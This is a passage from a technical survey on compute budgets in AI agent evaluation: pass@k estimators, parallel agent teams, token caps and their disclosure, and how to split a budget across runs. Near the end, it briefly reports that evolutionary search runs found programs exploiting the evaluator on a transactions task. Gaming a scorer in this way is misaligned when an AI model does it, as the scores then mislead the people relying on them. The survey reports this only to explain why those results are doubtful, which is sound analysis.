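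More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share after $k$ attempts falls like $k^{-b}$, a *power law*, when the density of tasks with success probability $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. A smaller $b$ means more very hard tasks. Halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many attempts, which is 2 times as many if $b=1$ but 16 times as many if $b=0.25$. If the model can never solve some tasks, the solved share levels off below 100%. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in Brown's experiments even with 10,000 attempts.

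Extending a short curve by eye is therefore risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that early results mostly reflect the number of easy problems, while later progress depends on the hard ones. They instead forecast results by fitting a distribution of success probabilities to the number of successes on each problem, and they make more attempts on problems that look hard. Their forecasts were much closer to the results of 10,000 actual attempts than those of earlier methods.

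No single summary number can replace that distribution. Bay and Yearick recommend reporting an "effective number of samples", which shrinks when attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. It describes how precisely the attempts measure a benchmark's average score but doesn't predict pass@k. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows this with two sets of tasks that have the same average success rate (10%) and the same correlation between attempts (0.1). With unlimited attempts, pass@k approaches 100% on one set and about 53% on the other. Both sets have at most ten effective samples, and putting ten into the usual formula gives 65%, which is wrong for both.

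### The expected best of several scores

When scores are graded, the natural counterpart of pass@k is the *expected best of N*, the average of the highest score among $N$ independent runs. The estimate works the same way as before. Take every group of $N$ runs from the pool, note the best score in each group and average the results. With $L$ runs sorted from lowest to highest as $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(L)}$, this equals

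$$\sum_{i=N}^{L} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{L}{N}}.$$

The numerator is the number of groups in which run $i$ is the best, since the other $N-1$ runs in such a group must all come from the $i-1$ runs ranked below it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, illustrate this with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best of one run is the mean, 5.4. Among the ten possible pairs, the best score is 4 once, 5 twice, 7 three times and 9 four times, so the expected best of two is

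$$\frac{4+2\times5+3\times7+4\times9}{10}=7.1.$$

For three, four and five runs it is 8.0, 8.6 and 9. The gain from each additional run shrinks from 1.7 to 0.4.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) contains a proof that this estimate is unbiased. Drawing with replacement would again give too low a figure, 6.76 instead of 7.1 for two runs. The right-hand end of the curve needs caution because the estimate for five runs out of five is the top score, which one lucky run determines.

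### What mean, spread and cost contribute

A rough formula shows what drives the curve. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ runs should lie near the level that about one run in $N$ exceeds. For a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like $e^{-u^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $u=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and so

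$$\text{expected best of } N\;\approx\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The square root overstates the gain, especially for few runs. The table compares it with the exact number of standard deviations.

| Runs | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | 1.18 | 2.15 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.26 |

A higher mean $\mu$ raises the expected best score by the same amount at every budget. The spread $\sigma$ matters more as the number of runs grows, and a method whose runs all score the same gains nothing from more runs. Cost affects the expected best only through the number of runs. If one run costs $c$ and the budget is $B$, then $N=B/c$, and the formula becomes $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(B/c)}$.

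Because the logarithm grows slowly, an expensive method can break even despite drawing far fewer runs. Suppose it costs ten times as much per run as a cheap method and its scores have the same spread. By the exact figures, its mean score must be 1.30 standard deviations higher to break even when the budget buys 20 cheap runs, 0.97 higher at 100 and 0.73 higher at 1,000.

### An experiment with 100 agents

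Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to compare three ways of spending a budget of 100 agents: 100 agents working alone, ten teams of ten, or one team of 100. Team members worked in separate environments without a manager, but could read and post on a shared forum. The evaluator then picked the best result. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for the researchers to run on their own GPUs. Each agent had 12 hours, or six on the browser task.

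The table shows the expected best score at 100 agents. The last two columns show the teams' measured advantage over the single agents and the advantage the normal model predicts from each method's mean and spread.

| Task | 100 single agents | Ten teams of ten | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson (formal proof) | 19.0 | 54.8 | +187.7% | +222.7% |
| KDA (GPU code) | 11.83 | 16.54 | +39.8% | +0.8% |
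| SwinMLP (GPU code) | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32.5% | +13.2% |
| Borden (groundwater) | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22.1% | +10.5% |
| Graph nodes (machine learning) | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17.0% | +12.7% |
| Browser exploit (security) | 6.00 | 7.00 | +16.7% | +20.8% |
| Expert placement (AI systems) | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9.2% | +5.7% |
| Dabic (geophysics) | 33.1 | 34.6 | +4.6% | −1.4% |
| Cantilever (structural design) | 11.50 | 11.70 | +1.7% | −17.5% |
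| Ad placement (optimisation) | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.7% | −28.0% |
| Active learning (machine learning) | 0.560 | 0.550 | −1.6% | −15.9% |
| Kimi-Linear (GPU code) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.9% | −7.2% |

Teams outperformed single agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 27%, but more than half of that comes from the formal-proof task, where single agents rarely made much progress. The median gain is 13%. At a budget of ten agents, one team beat the best of ten single agents on eight tasks, and the average gain was 10%.

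Single agents fell behind at larger budgets because running more of them helped less and less. The first 50 agents produced 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 produced. On the first GPU task in the table, eight of the ten teams scored higher than the best of about 100 single agents.

The comparison gives both sides the same number of agent-hours but not tokens. Team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as single agents, depending on the task. Matching the two sides on tokens would therefore allow more single agents, although curves this flat suggest that the extra agents would seldom close a large gap. A bigger weakness is that each task has only 10 or 11 team runs, so the expected best of ten teams depends heavily on the single best run.

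Wang and colleagues compared ten teams of ten with one team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten smaller teams did better by 8% to 30%. A single team gains nothing from the spread between runs, and the large teams tended to settle on one solution. But there were only one or two teams of 100 per task, and their forum showed only the newest posts and unread ones. Ten was not always the best team size either, since both teams of 50 on the graph task reached the maximum score of 100.

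The advantage also depends on the model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran eight of the tasks, teams led at every budget on three and tied on three. Single agents led slightly on the formal proof, and they led on the browser task until both methods reached the maximum.

### Small teams against a frontier model

Wang and colleagues also compared the Qwen teams with single agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving both sides the same dollar budget. A Qwen agent cost about $18 in GPU time on most tasks, and a team of ten cost about as much as one or two Sol agents.

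Several Qwen teams could be run for the price of five Sol agents, and the best of those teams beat the Sol agents on four of the eight tasks with enough data. On the formal proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for five Sol agents. Sol's scores were high but varied little between runs, so running more Sol agents added little.

The result depends on how the models are priced. When the researchers priced Qwen by its tokens at commercial rates instead of by GPU time, the best Qwen setup matched or beat five Sol agents on six of the eight tasks. They may also have overstated Sol's cost, because their logs didn't record which tokens were written to the cache and they charged all of Sol's new input at the higher cache-write rate.

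### Six hours or twelve

Longer sessions also make each attempt more expensive. On the graph task, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Under the normal model, doubling the cost would have been worthwhile only if the mean had risen by about 3.4 points. Two independent six-hour agents had an expected best score of 57.6 at the same total cost as one 12-hour agent.

A team of two scored 57.4 in six hours, so at this size the gain came from the second attempt and not from sharing. Teams of two pulled ahead at larger budgets, reaching 75.5 against 71.4 at 120 agent-hours, but the 75.5 is the best of only ten teams.

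The six-hour scores come from the halfway point of the 12-hour runs, and an agent with a six-hour deadline might have paced itself differently. The comparison also covers only one task and one model, so it doesn't establish how to divide a fixed budget between long and short runs in general.

### Where the normal model fails

The normal model's predictions were close for the graph task. Single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 agents was $52.1+2.51\times11.8$, or about 81.7, and the measured value was 81.5. For the best of ten teams, the model predicted 92.1 and the measured value was 95.1.

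However, it wrongly predicted that teams would lose on three of the 12 tasks: geophysics, structural design and ad placement. For example, many agents failed badly on ad placement, which lowered the mean to 62.0 and raised the standard deviation to 17.9. The model used a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so these failures made equally extreme successes appear likely. It estimated that the best of 100 agents would score about 107, but the scale ends at 100 and the measured value was 77.3.

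A ceiling on scores causes a similar error. On the first GPU task, single agents' scores piled up just below 12, and the normal formula missed nearly all of the teams' 40% advantage. The best run depends only on the upper end of the distribution, which the standard deviation describes poorly when many runs fail or hit a limit. The group-counting estimate is safer when the pool has enough runs, because it assumes no particular distribution. The normal formula is more useful for planning, when only a few runs exist.

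### When extra runs help

These gains all depend on being able to pick out the best run. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of an oracle that already knows the tests. Without one, extra attempts soon stop helping. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

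Bay and Yearick explain that voting stops improving because, as the number of attempts grows, it settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the error more certain. In another set of mathematics problems, 256 attempts produced a correct answer for 88% of problems, but voting selected one for only 45%. An automatic evaluator can also choose a bad solution that exploits a flaw in its scoring.

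The runs also need to fail in different ways. Repeated calls to one model are usually close to statistically independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found no common pattern in a model's errors across questions when every answer had its own random seed. It did find a pattern when the questions in a batch shared a seed or worked examples, so separate runs should not share either.

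Attempts that are independent in this sense can still be very similar. If a model nearly always chooses the same approach and that approach can't solve the task, $p$ is close to zero and a hundred runs will mostly repeat the same failure. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents looking for data to train a language model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same main source, and none had tested it against an alternative. They examined only 43 of the 447 available datasets. The case shows how little variety four copies of a model may bring, although these agents were not fully independent because they could read one another's files.

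More random output can help when a model makes many attempts. With one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A comparison at 100 attempts that keeps the settings chosen for one therefore underestimates the benefit of running more attempts.

A fresh attempt can also solve problems that a long run overlooks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had to rebuild a program and pass 949 hidden tests. It passed 706 after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20, because it kept testing cases it had invented and no longer returned to the features that were failing. A separate run of 4.3 hours passed 143 of the 235 tests that the long run still failed. That run used several agents, so the fresh start may not account for all of the improvement.

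### Parallel runs save time, not money

Ten parallel runs are no cheaper than ten in sequence, and on a pass-or-fail task they can cost more, because a sequence can stop at the first success. The expected number of runs in a sequence of at most $k$ is

$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots+(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

If each run succeeds with probability $p=0.2$, running up to ten in sequence and stopping at the first success takes about 4.5 runs on average. Ten parallel runs have the same 89% chance of at least one success but cost more than twice as much, unless the first success cancels the others. If each run takes an hour, the parallel version finishes within an hour, while the sequence takes about four and a half hours on average. When scores are graded and there is no target, there is no obvious point to stop early, so both versions cost the same.

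Splitting one task between several agents is different from running independent attempts at it, and it doesn't reliably save money either. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared concurrent and sequential work in 2,124 executions with three coding agents. Concurrency increased token use, and its effect on success varied between tools and tasks.

Parallel work also needs all its hardware at once. One team of 100 agents on one of Wang's GPU tasks used 140 high-end GPUs for 12 hours, and 100 of those GPUs were used only to test the agents' code.

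## How high should the cap be, and should the agent know it?

When attempts run in parallel, the cost of each run often depends on its cap. A low cap can stop runs that were about to succeed, while a high cap means the budget covers fewer runs. Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the agent about the cap.

### What happens at the cap

A cap can apply to one run, to all attempts at one task, or to a whole benchmark. Suppose that 99 tasks cost $0.20 each to solve and one costs $3. A cap of $1 per task leaves the expensive task unsolved, even though solving all 100 would cost only $22.80. A pooled cap of $100 would cover them all. But the order of the tasks matters under a pooled cap, because a few hopeless ones at the start can use up the money for the rest.

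A loop can usually record what a model call cost only after the call has finished, so it can overshoot its cap. One round of Sander's circle-packing run, for example, cost $2.70. If ten such runs shared a $30 cap, and all ten had a round in progress when recorded spending reached it, the final bill could be as high as $57.

The alternative, which Sander used, is to refuse any call that might exceed the cap and leave part of the budget unspent. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches in an experiment with coding agents. The software blocked a call if the tokens already used, plus the estimated next prompt and 512 tokens reserved for the reply, would exceed the cap. If a reply still took the total past the cap, the run ended and the program in that reply was not tested.

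Researchers must also decide how to score a run that the cap cuts off. An evolutionary loop can return its best candidate so far, but an agent that hasn't answered has nothing to return, and many benchmarks score it zero. When SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, exceeds its dollar limit, it avoids this by submitting whatever edits it has made.

A model's score can depend heavily on how unfinished answers are treated. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, school mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili. With a cap of 128 tokens per answer, it solved 2.6% of the German problems when unfinished answers scored zero. When the researchers instead forced it to answer at the cap by inserting the final-answer marker, it solved 25.7%.

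A tight cap can also change which method scores higher. On the Swahili problems, again with a cap of 128 tokens, reasoning in Swahili solved 8.7% and translating into English first solved 0.6%, probably because the translation used up tokens before the reasoning began. With a cap of 256 tokens, translating first solved more.

### Why a capped score is a lower bound

If the best-so-far curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the same agent would achieve with a larger budget. This is only certain if the evaluation counts the best answer in the run. If it counts the last answer, a longer run can score lower, because the agent may replace a good answer with a worse one.

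*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. In security and software work, an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Agents therefore run out of budget first on the longest tasks. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

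The cap affects estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 80% success. On AISI's security tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a cap of 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in these horizons was also about 60% steeper with the higher cap. Estimates made with the lower cap therefore understated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

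### Seven benchmarks with very large caps

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the same institute. The team tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The newest model dates from March 2026, so all six are behind today's best models.

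The main experiment used five benchmarks: FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), HealthBench (medical questions graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert questions from many fields). The team also reused earlier results from two security benchmarks, which brought the number of models to twelve. One was a set of 71 short hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the other was the simulated network attack with a cap of 100 million.

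Each model had five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model received a correct-or-incorrect verdict after every submission (or the number of points earned, on HealthBench), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. A run could include up to 999 submissions and counted as a success if any of them was correct. When the conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

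The table shows how many points the six models gained on average when the budget rose from the usual limit in published evaluations to the study's cap. Where published limits varied, the table uses the highest. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
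| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the cap was only 37% above the usual limit. Relative to the increase in the cap, scores rose faster there than on HLE. The usual limits for both software benchmarks are rough estimates, because published evaluations limit hours or turns and the team converted these into tokens using its own runs. Many evaluators allow much less than the highest limit, so they miss more of the gain. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

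The two largest gains should be read with some caution. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so its 11.7-point gain is about one and a half tasks. On HLE, some of the gain came from allowing extra guesses, whereas published evaluations normally accept one answer. The gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it was not. Even without that feedback, a run got credit for any correct submission, including one the model later abandoned.

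To judge whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope at the cap. If $y(B)$ is the score with a budget of $B$ tokens, the slope at cap $B$ is

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by $\log_{10}2$, about 0.30, converts it into points per tenfold increase. The team treated a curve as level if this slope was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

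By this measure, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, all six had levelled off on HealthBench, and results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. All ten models tested on the short hacking tasks were still improving at the cap, as were three of the five tested on the network attack. The threshold is too sensitive for a small sample. Each model had only 60 FrontierMath runs per condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5.

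A flat curve may also reflect the rule for ending a run. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A higher cap would have had little effect on those runs, but a different prompt or agent design might have had more. The study used only one simple agent design, so it cannot separate the limits of the models from those of the design.

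Few published scores include enough detail for such a check. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks and found that 69% stated no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

### One run against ten

The team also used the same runs to compare depth (one run that could use the whole budget) with width (ten runs that could each use a tenth of it). The table shows scores at the full cap, averaged over the six models, with the ten runs scored by pass@10. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

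| Benchmark | One run (%) | Ten runs (%) | Ten runs ahead from (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

A model can answer a medical question in a few thousand tokens, so even a small budget is enough for ten full attempts. A software task may require the model to read a lot of code before it can change anything. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 10 million tokens in total, one long run does better than ten runs of a million tokens each. Comparing parallel runs with one long run can therefore give opposite results at a smaller budget and a larger one.

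The 28-point lead on HealthBench is probably too large. In this comparison, a run succeeded if its best submission scored at least 0.38, and the AI judge's scoring errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. Runs had about three submissions on average, so ten runs produced about thirty scores, any of which could be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the judge scored too high about as often as too low. Such errors do cancel in an average, but taking the best of many scores favors answers that the judge overrated.

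On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several runs. On TerminalBench, the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of the six models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, although a difference of one or two tasks could explain this. The team concludes that newer models make better use of a long run. Part of the reason may be that a model that already solves most tasks in one run has less to gain.

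### Two purposes for a cap

These results don't point to one correct cap, because a cap can serve two purposes. One is to find out the most a model can do, which matters if a well-funded attacker might use it. For that purpose, evaluators need to keep raising the cap until raising it further stops helping. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

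The other purpose is to imitate ordinary use. The cap should then match what a user would pay, and the agent should get only the feedback a user could provide. A programmer can run tests after every attempt, but someone with a medical question can't tell the model whether each answer is right.

A tight cap can also yield more repairs per token. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, agents repaired 73.5% of faulty programs with almost no limit and 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens. But the cap reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. With a million tokens and enough similar bugs, the capped agent would repair about 850 and the other about 70. The capped agent would still be the worse choice for someone who needed one particular bug fixed.

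### Telling a coding agent its limit

Nabi and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to find out whether agents do better when they know about the cap. Their main test used qwen3-coder-30B, an open coding model, on 136 short Python programs with known bugs. The agent wrote a complete program on each turn, then learned how many hidden tests the program had passed. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts.

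The agents worked under five conditions, with four runs per program in each, for a total of 544 runs. The budget message gave the number of tokens and specified that both input and output counted. One group instead received a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length that described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. Runs without an enforced cap still had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

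| Message | Cap enforced | Programs repaired (%) | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5 | 1,179 |
| Neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9 | 1,053 |

The budget message lowered the repair rate by 2.8 points compared with the neutral sentence (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). This is consistent with no effect or a small harmful one, and it rules out the 10-point benefit that the team had set in advance as the smallest worth finding. Compared with no message, the neutral sentence raised the repair rate by 7.2 points and the budget message raised it by 4.4. Without the neutral sentence, the experiment would therefore have suggested that disclosure works.

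Other versions of the message did no better. With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, agents told the budget had a repair rate 4.2 points lower than agents given the neutral sentence. Showing a countdown of the remaining tokens on every turn led to a repair rate of 58.0%, compared with 58.7% for a neutral line in the same place. Three other wordings had repair rates between 54.3% and 58.7%.

It is unclear why the neutral sentence helped. The team tested only one such sentence, and its mention of an evaluation may have changed the model's behaviour. The agents also had little use for the information, since they had no tools to choose between and only about two attempts to plan. A stronger model with a large repository and hours of work ahead might respond differently.

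An announced limit can affect accuracy even if the agent never reaches it. Goyal and Ray kept the real cap at 2,048 tokens and changed only the number in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in Thai, it solved 63.2% of the problems when told the limit was 128 tokens and 58.1% when told it was 2,048. In German, the lower number seemed to reduce accuracy by 2.9 points, but the evidence was weak.

### Can an agent predict its own spending?

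A stated limit is useful only to an agent that has some idea how much of the budget the remaining work will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models could estimate this on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, real software bugs and a warehouse simulation. They first let each agent work without a budget and recorded how much it used. Then they replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

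For every combination of model and task, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software bugs, but its forecast range contained the true figure only 30% of the time. The range from the best forecaster, GPT-5.2 Instant, did so 44% of the time. In the warehouse simulation, extending past spending in a straight line often predicted the total cost as well as the agents did.

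The agents were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run the first time the model declared the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings do not account for the tokens needed to ask for the forecasts.

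Lin and colleagues found that training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish a puzzle from 26% to about 90%. Estimating how much more budget it would need was harder, and its ranges still missed the true figure more than half the time.

### Web-search agents that see their remaining calls

Telling the agent its cap looks more useful when the cap is on tool calls, which are easier to count than tokens. Liu and colleagues built Budget Tracker, which shows a web-search agent after every tool result how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain, with an instruction to make the best use of what is left. At the start, the agent also gets short advice on how to search with a large or small budget.

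The tests covered three models and three sets of questions, with a cap of 100 uses per tool. The tracker raised average accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several of these gains are within the variation between runs, but nine gains out of nine are unlikely to be due to chance.

The tracker also made agents spend more under the same cap, so part of the gain could come from the extra spending. On BrowseComp, with a cap of 10 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the tracker at 6.8 cents per question, and 10.3% without it at 5.2 cents. Raising the cap to 30 without the tracker cost 8.0 cents and gave only 10.5%, so spending alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the experiment didn't compare the tracker with a neutral message, and the tracker's advice might have helped even without its numbers.

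The same team's larger system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), plans around its remaining budget. It lists the clues in a question, decides which to search for first, and checks each proposed answer against all of them. It then continues, changes direction or starts again, depending on what it finds and how much budget is left. On BrowseComp, with the same model and a cap of 100 uses per tool, BATS scored 24.6%, compared with 12.6% for the standard agent.

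The cap was the same but the spending was not. BATS keeps working until it has used up its allowance for one of the tools, whereas the standard agent usually stopped long before its limit and cost only about $0.10 per question. Results from partial versions of the system suggest where the 12 points came from:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 12.6 |
| With Budget Tracker | 14.6 |
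| With planning and answer-checking as well | 18.7 |
| With new attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6 |

About half of the gain came from the last step, in which BATS uses the rest of its budget after finding an answer that passes its own check. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues let the standard agent start new attempts until it had also used up its tool budget, then took its most common answer. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS still did better at every budget they tested, and also at similar cost.

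### Agents that ignore a larger budget

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents change their behaviour when the stated budget changes. Each task comes with a budget and a price list in invented units. A local search costs 18, reading a document 22, and a "deep research" tool 260. An agent that goes over budget fails, even if its answer is right.

On 115 questions, the agent could find the answer only with the deep research tool, and the complete route required about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the tool with a budget of 202, which was reasonable because that budget was too small for the route. It used the tool on one question with a budget of 370 and on three with a budget of 644. In most cases, it called no tools.

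On another 72 questions, a cheap search was enough. As the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, average spending rose from 34 to 90 units for GPT-5.4, from 122 to 191 for Claude Sonnet and from 116 to 248 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of questions, although none of them required it.

Wu and colleagues always told the agents their budget, so they didn't test whether agents would do better without knowing it. Their results do show that agents can stay within a budget without using it sensibly. GPT-5.4 was cheap mostly because it gave up or guessed early, and it succeeded on only 3.9% of the benchmark's 304 tasks.

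### The same cap and the same information

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents could do different things with the information. The standard web-search agent made only about 14 of its 100 allowed searches, so a reminder of the unused calls could prompt it to keep looking. For the coding agents, between 39% and 47% of capped runs ended because the budget ran out, and a reminder could not give them another attempt.

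The form of the message probably matters too. Budget Tracker counted something the agent could easily control and added advice on how to use it. The coding agents saw a token count, which models are bad at forecasting, and most versions of their message included no advice. Updating the number on every turn doesn't seem to be enough, since the coding agents' countdown had no effect. But the experiments also used different models, and only the coding experiment tested a neutral message. Nobody can tell how much of Budget Tracker's benefit comes from the budget itself until someone repeats the neutral-message test with web-search agents.

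When comparing methods, the safest rule is to give each one the same cap and the same information about it. If one agent is shown its remaining budget after every step, the other should be shown its own in the same words and at the same points. If the budget display is what is being tested, the other agent should get a neutral message of similar length instead. The same rules for calls in progress and unfinished runs should apply to both. The results should include what each method spent, because equal caps don't guarantee equal spending.

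## Is a fixed budget better spent on one long run or many short ones?

A budget of 800 proposals can pay for one run of 800 iterations, four runs of 200, or forty runs of 20. With $k$ runs of $t$ iterations each, the budget is

$$B = k\times t,$$

and the result is the best score that any of the $k$ runs finds. Testing every split separately would be expensive, but a team that has logged enough runs can work out most of the answers without new model calls.

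### Filling the grid from finished runs

Suppose the logs contain 40 runs of 200 iterations. To estimate the result of five 60-iteration runs, the team cuts every log off at iteration 60, notes each run's best score, and calculates the expected best of five from those scores. Repeating this for every number of runs $k$ up to 40 and every run length $t$ up to 200 fills a grid of 8,000 cells. The best split for a budget of $B$ iterations is the highest-scoring cell with $k\times t\le B$.

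The grid cannot include runs longer than the 200 iterations logged, so with a budget of 800 it starts at four runs rather than one. Replay is also accurate only if a run would have made the same proposals under a shorter limit, which is not true of an agent that paces itself to a deadline. Because prompts in evolutionary search grow as a run proceeds, late iterations use more tokens than early ones, so a budget counted in proposals somewhat favours long runs.

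### Three methods on five tasks

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) filled such a grid for OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve in *Evolution or Illusion?*. The model (gpt-5-mini), the five tasks and the 40 runs of 200 iterations match those in the IBM team's token comparison. Each method had a full budget of 8,000 proposals per task. The table shows the best split of a tenth of that budget (800 proposals) on the three computer-systems tasks, written as runs × iterations.

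| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

On PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. Oved and colleagues conclude that the right split depends on the method, the task and the budget. On PRISM, however, the split made very little difference to the scores. A single full-length OpenEvolve run (200 iterations) averaged 26.240 and the best of all forty scored 26.256, so no split in the grid could have improved on a single full-length run by more than 0.06%.

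The two wide splits on the transactions task are also doubtful, because OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve both found programs there that exploited the evaluator. The other six splits in the table are fairly similar, with four to seven runs of 114 to 198 iterations.

With the full 8,000 proposals, the best splits used 32 to 40 runs and 40 to 171 iterations. The team takes this as a sign that many searches run too long. But when $k$ is 40, the best depth is the iteration at which the top run found its best program. For AdaEvolve on Cloudcast, that was iteration 83, which is weak evidence of when a typical run should stop because it comes from one event in one run.

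### Rankings at one run and at forty

The grid also shows how the ranking of methods depends on the number of runs. Each cell in the next table gives the expected score of one full-length run, then the best score from forty runs.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
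| Transactions | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty. On the Heilbronn problem, it overtakes AdaEvolve by a small margin. The leader stays the same on the other three tasks, although one of them has the exploited evaluator.

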